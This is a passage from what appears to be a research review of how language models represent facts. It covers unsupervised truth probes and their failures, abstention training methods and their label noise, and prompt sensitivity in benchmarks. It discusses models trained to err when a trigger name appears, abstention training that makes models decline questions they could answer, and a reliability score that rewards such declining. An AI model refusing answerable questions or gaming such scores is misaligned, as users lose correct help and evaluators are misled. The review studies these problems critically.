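Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave an early reason to hope that probes would be steadier than answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the tester writes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and records the hidden state for each. Subtracting the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and likewise for the "No" texts, removes most of the difference between the two words themselves. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training minimises

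loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after correcting their bias towards one option. Its accuracy also varied less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the answers. When Burns and colleagues started the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed above 82 percent.

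These results are encouraging, but averages can hide changes in individual answers. In most of the datasets, the model also had a text to classify or complete, such as a film review, so the results are weak evidence about how well it recalls facts.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss is not specific to knowledge. A probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. It does this by setting *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The theorem does not show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

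Researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS had previously separated positive reviews from negative ones. With the added words, its accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, perfectly predicted which word had been added. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a third test, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer.

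*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the words "Yes" and "No". CCS then finds the next most prominent difference, which may not be truth.

Ordinary prompt changes also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, CCS and similar methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a standard prompt and better when the prompt began by asking for a literal reading of each question. The differences were less systematic in the other models. This is compatible with Burns and colleagues' results, because a method can be less sensitive to the prompt than the model's answers are on average and still depend heavily on it in a difficult test. But testers are left with no principled way to decide which prompt reveals what the model knows.

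### Truth probes under rewording

Later studies mostly use labelled statements. They test whether a probe trained on ordinary statements still works on reworded ones, and whether a new probe trained on the reworded statements works. If the first probe fails, the truth direction may only have moved. If the new probe also fails, the hidden states themselves probably separate true from false less well.

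Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes and tested ten models on statements with typing errors, stray punctuation or unusual word order, and on French and Spanish translations. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) all had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, but P(True) fell fastest, with a standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one.

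In that comparison, the probes were somewhat more robust than the output. This advantage may not carry over to larger models, since the non-linear probe was least robust in the largest model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, while P(True) became slightly more robust with size. For facts that the model answered correctly on a standard benchmark, AUC started higher but fell about as fast.

Haller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the knowledge itself is brittle. Typing errors and faulty machine translations could explain part of the result, because they can garble a statement so badly that no reader could judge it. The researchers acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural, and they left out ordinary paraphrases because these are hard to generate reliably.

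*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested paraphrases but kept the original truth direction. The researchers had further trained the models on wrong answers. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases, whether the researchers had replaced words, rearranged sentences or translated the questions into another language and back. With 106 questions at each level, the lower scores are hard to tell from chance. The drop suggests that the direction had captured something specific to the original questions. It may be smaller in models without this unusual training.

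A probe's performance also depends on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues found that probes from layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B were nearly perfect on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". On negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUC close to zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that had learned only whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern. Probes from the middle layers worked on both types of statement.

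Adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one, and a probe trained without the question failed in some layers when the question was present. However, different wordings of the question produced very similar directions. The model seems to be in a different state when it is asked to judge a statement than when it only reads one, and the exact wording matters less within that state. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

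### Truth probes in other languages

Probes often work in a language they were not trained on, but how well they work depends on the model and the pair of languages. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained probes in English or Hindi to detect wrong answers and tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Their AUC ranged from 0.876 to 0.991, and in ten of twelve comparisons it was within 0.05 of the AUC of a probe trained on Hinglish.

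The probes did worse in English than in Hindi, with a best AUC of 0.77 to 0.84 in English and at least 0.89 in Hindi. Models usually know more in English, so a higher AUC cannot simply mean more knowledge. Wrong answers in Hindi may differ from right ones in a way that is easier to detect, such as fluency.

Results for other languages are more mixed. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that probes transferred between English and Arabic in some of the six models it tested, including Phi4-mini and Ministral. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), detectors trained in English did worse in other languages. Detectors trained on English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu together performed nearly as well as detectors trained on each language separately. The hidden states evidently contain information about correctness in all five languages, but a tester may need labelled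 examples in each one to read it.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe learns whatever best predicts its labels, which record what is true or what someone believes is true. If another feature predicts the labels as well as truth does, the probe may learn that feature instead. This is a small-scale version of the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an exact example. When a model follows an instruction about what to answer, it can be possible to work out the truth from the prescribed answer, and vice versa. A probe trained only on such cases can learn either one, and it will pass any test of similar cases. It may then fail in a new setting, even though another linear probe could still read the truth from the same hidden states. The remedy is to include test cases in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ.

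*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trains models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Even then, linear probes on the hidden states usually indicate the right answer, especially in the middle layers. This is good evidence that hidden states can hold a correct answer that the output contradicts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, because these models clearly had the knowledge and gave the right answers whenever Bob was absent.

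A probe can also learn which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes that read the model's own hidden states did no better than probes that read another model's. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Developers who use such a probe to choose examples for abstention training may therefore be selecting questions that are hard for models in general. Question difficulty cannot explain the results in *Inside-Out*, where the probe ranks answers to the same question, but agreement between models about which answers are plausible might. If a probe on Mistral's hidden states ranked Gemma's candidate answers as well as a probe on Gemma's own, the *Inside-Out* result would be weaker evidence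 of what Gemma in particular has stored.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. When a wrong answer draws on real associations the model has learned, the hidden states look much like those for a correct answer, and standard detectors fail. Wrong answers without such associations are easier to detect. "BMW" for the Volvo B58 is probably one of the harder-to-detect errors, since BMW also makes a B58. The probe in *Inside-Out* got that case right, but one example cannot show how often it would get similar cases right.

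The training text could provide an independent check. Ye and colleagues note that studies of a model's answers or internal states rarely examine its training data. For a model with public training data, such as OLMo, a tester could search the data for each fact, then compare how often the probe ranks the right answer first for facts that appear there and for facts that do not. If the two rates were similar, the probe would be detecting plausible answers rather than stored ones.

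## Training a model to say it does not know

Developers train models to abstain, that is, to reply "I don't know" or similar instead of guessing. They usually start by asking the model a large set of questions and sorting them into known and unknown. They then train it to answer the known ones and decline the rest. If the sorting depends on the wording or decoding setting used, the model learns from some labels that a different wording or setting would have reversed.

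### How a label can be wrong

The best-known method is R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as finding the questions the model answers wrongly, changing their target answers to a reply such as "I don't know", and training the model on the resulting data.

In an invented example, a model has two likely answers to a question about Oasis's first gig, and a small change in wording switches which one is more likely.

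| Wording | Boardwalk (right) | Apollo (wrong) | Label from greedy decoding | Label from one sample at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | 0.55 | 0.45 | Known | Unknown 45 percent of the time |
| Where was Oasis's first show? | 0.45 | 0.55 | Unknown | Unknown 55 percent of the time |

A developer who uses greedy decoding and the second wording will train the model to deny knowing a fact that it states correctly under the first. Developers want the training to carry over to new questions, so the model may then decline to answer the first wording too. If the developer instead samples a single answer, whether the fact is labeled known or unknown is close to a coin toss under either wording. Labels made with thinking off will also mark as unknown some facts that the model recalls only with thinking.

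Such borderline facts are common. When Gekhman and colleagues sorted questions with SliCK, 23 percent were MaybeKnown, meaning the greedy answer was right with some sets of solved examples and wrong with others. A developer who used only one set could have labeled any of these questions known or unknown, depending on the set. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, rewording changed whether GPT-4.1 was right on nearly 9 percent of SimpleQA questions.

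*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter variant of R-Tuning that draws ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. A question the model answers correctly 60 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of passing this filter. The filter removes most of the noise from sampling, but all ten answers come from one wording. If the model always gets a fact right under one wording and always gets it wrong under another, the question still passes, and its label depends on which wording the developer used.

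### Confidence measures that disagree

Developers can also sort questions by how confident the model seems. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six ways of doing this on multiple-choice questions:

- compare the probability of the answer with a cutoff;
- ask the model for a confidence score and compare that with a cutoff;
- train a classifier on the model's hidden states;
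- ask the model whether its answer is correct;
- ask the model whether it needs more information;
- add "None of the above" to the options and see whether the model picks it.

They then made changes that should not affect what a model knows, such as adding spaces or typos, shuffling the answer options, or putting one simple solved example before the question. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, shuffling the options reversed between 3 and 39 percent of the verdicts, depending on the method and the model. Adding the solved example reversed between 1 and 44 percent.

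Zhao and colleagues mainly report a stricter number, which combines the overlap between the questions judged known in both versions with the overlap between those judged unknown. It fell to 4 percent when Mistral 7B saw a solved example and then had to say whether it needed more information. The two versions still gave the same verdict on 79 percent of questions, because both judged most questions known. But of the questions that either version judged unknown, only 2 percent were unknown in both. This last figure matters most for abstention training, because the questions judged unknown become the "I don't know" examples. The overlap was probably so low because the model copied the "No" at the end of the solved example, which meant that no more information was needed.

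The verdict on whether a model knows an answer can also stay the same when the answer changes. For Mistral, the cutoff on answer probability gave the same verdict with and without the solved example on 99 percent of questions. But among the questions judged known both times, Mistral chose the same answer only 68 percent of the time.

Different methods often gave contradictory results on identical prompts. For Mistral, the confidence score and the "None of the above" option gave the same verdict on 54 percent of MMLU questions but only 7 percent of questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Two coin flips would agree half the time, so 7 percent suggests that one method accepted nearly every question and the other rejected nearly every question. Zhao and colleagues report that the methods rejected very different shares of questions. Better cutoffs might therefore remove much of the disagreement,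 so the 7 percent is weak evidence that the methods rank questions differently by the model's confidence. With the current cutoffs, however, the two methods will still give a developer almost opposite training data.

### What fine-tuning does to known facts

Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets from each SliCK category, always with the right answer as the target, and tested it on other facts. The table gives accuracy in percent. Training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, except in the last column, where it continued for 50 passes through the data.

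| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown facts | MaybeKnown facts | All test questions, long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 41.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown examples worked better than training on HighlyKnown ones, mostly because the model did better on MaybeKnown test facts. Training on half-known facts seems to help the model produce other half-known facts. Unknown examples hurt accuracy the most, especially in long training, after which the model got only 55.8 percent of HighlyKnown facts right.

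Kaplan and colleagues investigated why learning new facts can make a model get old ones wrong. They trained Qwen 2.5 on HighlyKnown and Unknown facts together and tracked its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts left out of the training. Accuracy peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. It did not fall when the training included no Unknown facts. In another experiment, they taught the model invented facts about places. The model began to make mistakes about real cities when the places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", but names made of random characters caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

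"I don't know" contains no new fact, so using it as the training target should avoid this interference. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on a training set that was half Known and half Unknown. When trained on the real answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0 percent right, but only 38.8 percent after long training. When "I don't know" replaced the answers in the Unknown half, the model answered 58.7 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, and long training did not lower that accuracy.

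However, right answers fell from 43 to about 36 percent of all test questions, and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 percent. The training removed roughly one right answer for every five wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues had labelled these facts far more carefully than R-Tuning does, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain the whole loss of right answers.

### Dropping the doubtful cases

GeoDe, the method that An, Lou and colleagues propose, discards questions on which the label is doubtful. It first labels 10,000 questions from TriviaQA by whether the model answers them correctly and trains a linear probe to predict these labels from the hidden state. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions. GeoDe then applies the probe to a second set of questions and measures how far each one lies from the boundary:

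distance = |*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*| ÷ √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

Here the *h* values are the numbers in the hidden state, and the *w* values and *b* are the probe's weights. The abstention training uses only the quarter of questions furthest from the boundary.

To score the result, An and colleagues compare the trained model with the original. They call a question known if the original model answered it correctly. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the numbers of known questions that the trained model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines, and let *d* and *e* be the numbers of unknown questions that it answers wrongly and declines. Then

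helpfulness = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d*)

truthfulness = 2*e* ÷ (2*e* + *c* + *d*)

and reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. A model with *a* = 80, *b* = 5, *c* = 15, *d* = 30 and *e* = 70 gets about 74 percent for helpfulness, 76 for truthfulness and 75 for reliability. The table gives reliability in percent, for the version of GeoDe that reads the hidden state before the model begins its answer.

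| Test questions | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3 8B, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe scores between half a point and five points higher in every row. But the score depends on the same kind of noisy label that GeoDe removes from the training data. If the original model missed a question by chance, the question counts as unknown, and the trained model's score rises if it declines to answer. A right answer adds nothing to the score, because the formulas have no term for right answers to questions labelled unknown. A model can therefore score higher by learning to say it does not know facts it could recall.

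It is also unclear whether training should leave out doubtful cases, because MaybeKnown examples were so useful in the SliCK experiments. The two results don't directly contradict each other. Gekhman and colleagues measured how well a model answers when it must answer, while An and colleagues measured how well it decides whether to answer, and a question near the probe's boundary need not be MaybeKnown. Still, a model trained only on clear cases has no examples of how to handle half-known facts, which users will often ask about. A fair test would take one set of MaybeKnown questions and compare keeping the right answer as the target, replacing it with "I don't know", and leaving the questions out. It would then count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on new MaybeKnown facts.

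### Training on confidence instead of correctness

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used no reference answers. They had each model answer the training questions with greedy decoding and averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer. They then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer, right or wrong, to the rest.

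They compared this with a version of R-Tuning on six Llama and Qwen3 models with between one and eight billion parameters, and adjusted the cutoff so that both methods answered about the same share of questions. The share of answers that were wrong fell by similar amounts with both methods. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 44.5 percent to 14.9 percent with R-Tuning and to 16.4 percent without reference answers. The differences between the methods were within the margin of error for all six models, although a test with 700 questions could have missed a small difference.

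Both methods made the models decline far too often. Llama 3.1 8B, trained without reference answers, answered only 38 percent of the questions. It was right on about 32 percent of all questions, compared with about 55 percent for the untrained model, assuming that model answered nearly all of them. Asaria and colleagues report about seven useful abstentions for every one that replaced a right answer. That ratio probably comes from a different cutoff, since the figures in their main comparison imply a ratio between 1.6 and 4, depending on the model.

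Low probability also cannot reveal errors that the model makes confidently. In one breakdown, the model made such errors on 36 percent of all questions, and the training taught it to repeat them. Cheang and colleagues found a similar limit when they used correctness labels. They trained models to refuse questions whose wrong answers were unrelated to anything the models had learned about the subject. The models then refused only 28 percent of questions whose wrong answers drew on a real association, as "BMW" does for the Volvo B58. Training directly on these association-based errors raised the refusal rate to only 33 percent.

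Another approach rewards each answer separately. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, have the model answer a question ten times and mark each answer "sure" or "unsure". They group answers that mean the same thing, then reward the model for marking answers "sure" in groups of five or more and "unsure" in smaller groups. If six answers name the Boardwalk, three the Apollo and one the Ritz, the model learns to mark the Boardwalk "sure" and the other two "unsure". R-Tuning would have reduced these ten answers to a single label. A second reward, for correct answers, discourages the model from repeating one wrong answer and marking it "sure".

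An and Xu trained on ParaRel, where R-Tuning gave Llama 3 8B a higher reliability score (79.0) than the new method did (74.3). The order reversed on other datasets, including TriviaQA, where R-Tuning scored 49.5 and the new method 70.8. R-Tuning had cut Llama's share of right answers on TriviaQA from 68.4 to 26.3 percent, so the model had mostly learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The group sizes still depend on the sampling temperature. If three single-token answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 at temperature 1, the group for the most probable answer averages 4.5 of the ten answers. At temperature 0.5, that answer's probability rises to 0.55 and its group averages 5.5, so it reaches the five needed for "sure" more often. All ten answers also come from the same wording, so the model learns from the reward only how consistent it is under that wording.

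### Stating a threshold in the prompt

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the use. A wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong answer in a pub quiz. Some researchers therefore state a threshold in the prompt and score the model accordingly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and none for an abstention, where τ is the threshold. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

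*p*(1 − τ) − (1 − *p*)τ = *p* − τ

so the model should answer whenever *p* is above τ. With a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one costs 0.85.

They used this score to train Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. Before this training, the model answered 79 percent of the test questions with the threshold in its prompt, and got 43 percent of those wrong. The trained versions answered between 28 and 46 percent and got 22 to 31 percent of those wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions they answered by only about two points, whether or not the penalty during training had followed the stated threshold.

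Terven and colleagues point to a difficulty in the reward. Training compares each sampled response with the average of the other responses to the same question. If the model answers in every sample, raising the threshold τ lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The threshold therefore affects learning only when the model answers in some samples and abstains in others.

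Terven and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it to judge whether a given answer was right. On TriviaQA, this selector let through more answers than a filter based on the original model's own judgment (30.9 instead of 20.2 percent), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5 instead of 23.0 percent). On Natural Questions, which it had not been trained on, 43 percent of the answers it let through were wrong, and it scored slightly worse than a system that never answers. Part of that shortfall may be due to the automatic grader, which accepted only exact matches. A manual check found 40 right answers that it had marked wrong.

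Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that a tester can easily mistake a model's reaction to the prompt for a decision based on confidence. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 factual questions. With a stated confidence threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 20 percent of the time on average. After Moon added a line telling them to reply only with the answer or "I abstain", they abstained 91 percent of the time. Yet with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

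Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, and their decisions on individual questions were inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. The worst model broke this rule, or its equivalent at other thresholds, on up to 40 percent of questions. The models barely reacted to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, so poor self-knowledge is not the only cause.

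Training did not reliably fix this. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow two stated thresholds, but adding one line to the prompt made the model stop abstaining. Larger models may do better. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

### The "Unknown" option

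Offering an option to abstain can also change how a trained model answers. In their true-or-false logic test, Ling and colleagues ran three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, with and without the "Unknown" option. Adding it lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model generated an explanation that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

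Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have answered many of these questions. When they removed the extra option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66 percent right. Guessing between true and false would get 50 percent right, so if the models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew only about a third of the answers (0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 2 = 0.66). The other two thirds of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty.

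The result is only weak evidence about how models recall facts. In logic problems, "Unknown" can also be a correct answer, meaning that the premises neither prove nor disprove the statement, and the models gave that reason for at least 94.6 percent of their abstentions. On four-option questions about science, medicine and general academic subjects, adding "Unknown" as an option changed accuracy by less than three points, and the models chose it at most 2.5 percent of the time. The multiple-choice format does not explain this difference, because the effect on logic problems remained when Ling and colleagues gave them lettered options. Further training to follow instructions made the smaller of Google's Gemma 4 models choose "Unknown" much more often, but made little difference to the largest.

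### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that abstention depends on the model's confidence as well as on the prompt. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option ones and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave its chosen answer as a measure of its confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining. A rise of ten percentage points in the original confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

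The researchers then tested for cause and effect in Gemma 3 27B, whose hidden states they could change. They averaged the model's hidden states on questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and subtracted the average for questions where that preference was weak. Adding the difference to the hidden states on new questions cut abstention to 7.0 percent, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5 percent.

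This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but it may not be a signal of being right. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions partly by how much probability the model gave to declining, so the change to the hidden states may simply have reduced its tendency to decline. GPT-4o's abstentions were also not very selective. Without the option to decline, it got 63.7 percent of the questions right. With it, the model got 30.0 percent right and 13.4 percent wrong, and declined the rest. It therefore lost about 34 percentage points of right answers while avoiding 23 points of wrong ones. The prompt had encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

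In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question, rated their confidence, and only then learned that they could withdraw the answer. In four models tested without a thinking step, the ratings predicted withdrawal better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUC of 0.13. For the probabilities of the answers, the median difference was only 0.02. A developer who labels training questions by the model's stated confidence may therefore mostly teach it to decline questions it would have declined anyway.

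### Rewording and translation

A model that abstains because it lacks a fact should abstain however the question is worded. Direct tests of this seem to be rare, although in the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4o declined more questions after they were reworded. The nearest dedicated test, *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), concerns safety refusals. It starts from 2,000 prompts and builds groups of harmless paraphrases to find cases where a model accepts one paraphrase and refuses another. Safety refusals depend on whether a request sounds dangerous, so these results may not apply to abstentions caused by missing facts.

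More is known about rewording the instruction to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to the prompt they had used to state a threshold for GPT-4o, so they had another model write 20 paraphrases of it. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained more than 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 100 percent, where it should nearly always abstain. They used the paraphrase that worked best, which is reasonable for studying the mechanism but overstates how well Gemma follows such instructions.

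The wording of an instruction seems to affect how often a model refuses to answer more than which questions it refuses. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a Refusal Index to measure how closely a model's refusals match its errors. The index is the rank correlation between the model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. It equals 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong. They estimate it by letting the model refuse questions in one run, then making it answer those questions in another.

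Pan and colleagues used four system prompts that encouraged or discouraged refusal. For five models on SimpleQA, the relative difference between the runs with the most and the fewest refusals averaged 0.98 for the refusal rate and 0.07 for the index. The average for the index understates how much it varied, because the changes ranged from −0.19 to +0.42 and partly cancelled out, but the index still changed much less than the refusal rate.

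Most of the evidence across languages comes from other kinds of tasks. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, with a prompt that raised abstention in every model. Multilingual models such as Gemma 4 31B flagged unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly declined more solvable problems in French than in English, and the most in Greek. Models adapted to French or Greek abstained most in that language, whether or not the problem was solvable.

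Disagreement between a model's answers in different languages can be a reason to abstain. *MKA* (2025) translates a question into several related languages, has the model answer in each, and uses the agreement between the answers to decide whether to reply. This improved results by 15.5 percent even in English, according to the summary in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). *CausalAbstain* (2025) collects feedback on an answer in several languages and decides by vote whether to abstain. Both methods would catch a model that names the Boardwalk in English and the Apollo in Korean, but not one that had learned the same mistake in every language.

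### Three meanings of "I don't know"

Much of the confusion over labels arises because "I don't know" can mean different things. It can mean that the model's answer would probably be wrong, that the model has not stored the fact, or that its answer would change if someone reworded the question. The next table applies these three tests to four invented facts about a band.

| Fact | How the model behaves | Answer probably wrong? | Fact not stored? | Answer would change? |
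|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Right under every wording | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Manager | Right as asked, wrong under other wordings | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| Studio | Answers vary and are wrong, but right after the opening of the band's article | Abstain | Answer | Abstain |
| Record label | Same wrong answer every time | Abstain | Abstain | Answer |

For most users, the chance of a wrong answer matters most, and a tester can measure it by scoring answers against a reference. R-Tuning and the threshold methods aim to reduce it. Whether a question should be labelled as known then depends on how people will use the model, including the wording and language of their questions, the temperature and the thinking mode. A developer who labels each question from one greedy answer to one wording tests the model under only one set of conditions. Asking each question in several wordings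 and languages, with thinking on if users will have it on, would give a success rate instead of a yes or no, and the developer could then use a threshold to decide how to treat doubtful cases.

Whether a model has stored a fact is a poor guide to whether it should answer, because it can store the fact and still give the wrong answer. Storage matters more for what the model does next, since more thinking may recover a stored fact, but the model needs a search tool to find a missing one. Tests with impossible questions measure neither case well. *Stick to What You Know* found that a model trained on claims it could consistently recall was much better at refusing questions about invented concepts or with false premises, but a model can spot an invented word without being able to tell which real facts it lacks.

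Whether an answer survives rewording is the easiest of the three to check because it requires no reference answers. This test catches the manager and the studio but misses the record label, as would tests for low probability or disagreement between languages. Only a comparison with an outside source would expose that error. The rewording test also makes the model withhold the manager's name from someone who asks in the wording that works. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was" followed by the name would avoid that. An and Xu's method comes close to training this kind of reply, since it keeps the answer and adds "unsure".

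## Capability evaluations

Developers and testers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. An evaluator puts every question into the same template, runs the model with one set of decoding settings, and reports the share of correct answers. The same choices decide whether a model seems to know a single fact, but in a benchmark, one template affects every question. If that template suits a model badly, the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

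On multiple-choice benchmarks, the evaluator can also score a model without having it write an answer. In log-likelihood scoring, software calculates the probability the model gives to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This takes little compute and needs no sampling, but the result depends on the exact text of the options.

### Early studies of formats and instructions

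*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how accuracy varies when only the layout of a prompt changes, such as its punctuation, spacing, capital letters or option numbering. The study tested LLaMA 2 and Falcon models on 53 tasks, with ten sampled formats for each. The spread between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across a task's formats had a median of 7.5 points and reached 76 points for LLaMA 2 13B. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points.

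Chance may account for part of the typical spread. If a model got about half of 1,000 questions right under each of ten equally good formats, with independent errors, its best score would exceed its worst by about five points on average. Chance cannot explain a spread of 76 points, and it does not easily explain why the higher-scoring model sometimes changed with the format. When one of LLaMA 2 13B and 70B led by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under a second format 14 percent of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76 percent of these reversals.

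In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions, using about 240 paraphrases for some tasks. Small edits had large and inconsistent effects. In tasks that ask for a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 points.

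In 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues also found two paraphrases that gave mostly opposite rankings of the models. They were looking for the most extreme of the 28,680 pairs that 240 paraphrases make, so this is less surprising than it sounds. Their measure of agreement across all paraphrases is better evidence. It equals 1 when every paraphrase gives the same ranking, and it was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten simple word tasks.

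The models in both studies are now old, and the scoring was strict. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, and Mizrahi and colleagues accepted only exact string matches on many of their tasks. A template that led a model to phrase a correct answer differently would therefore appear to make the model less capable.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

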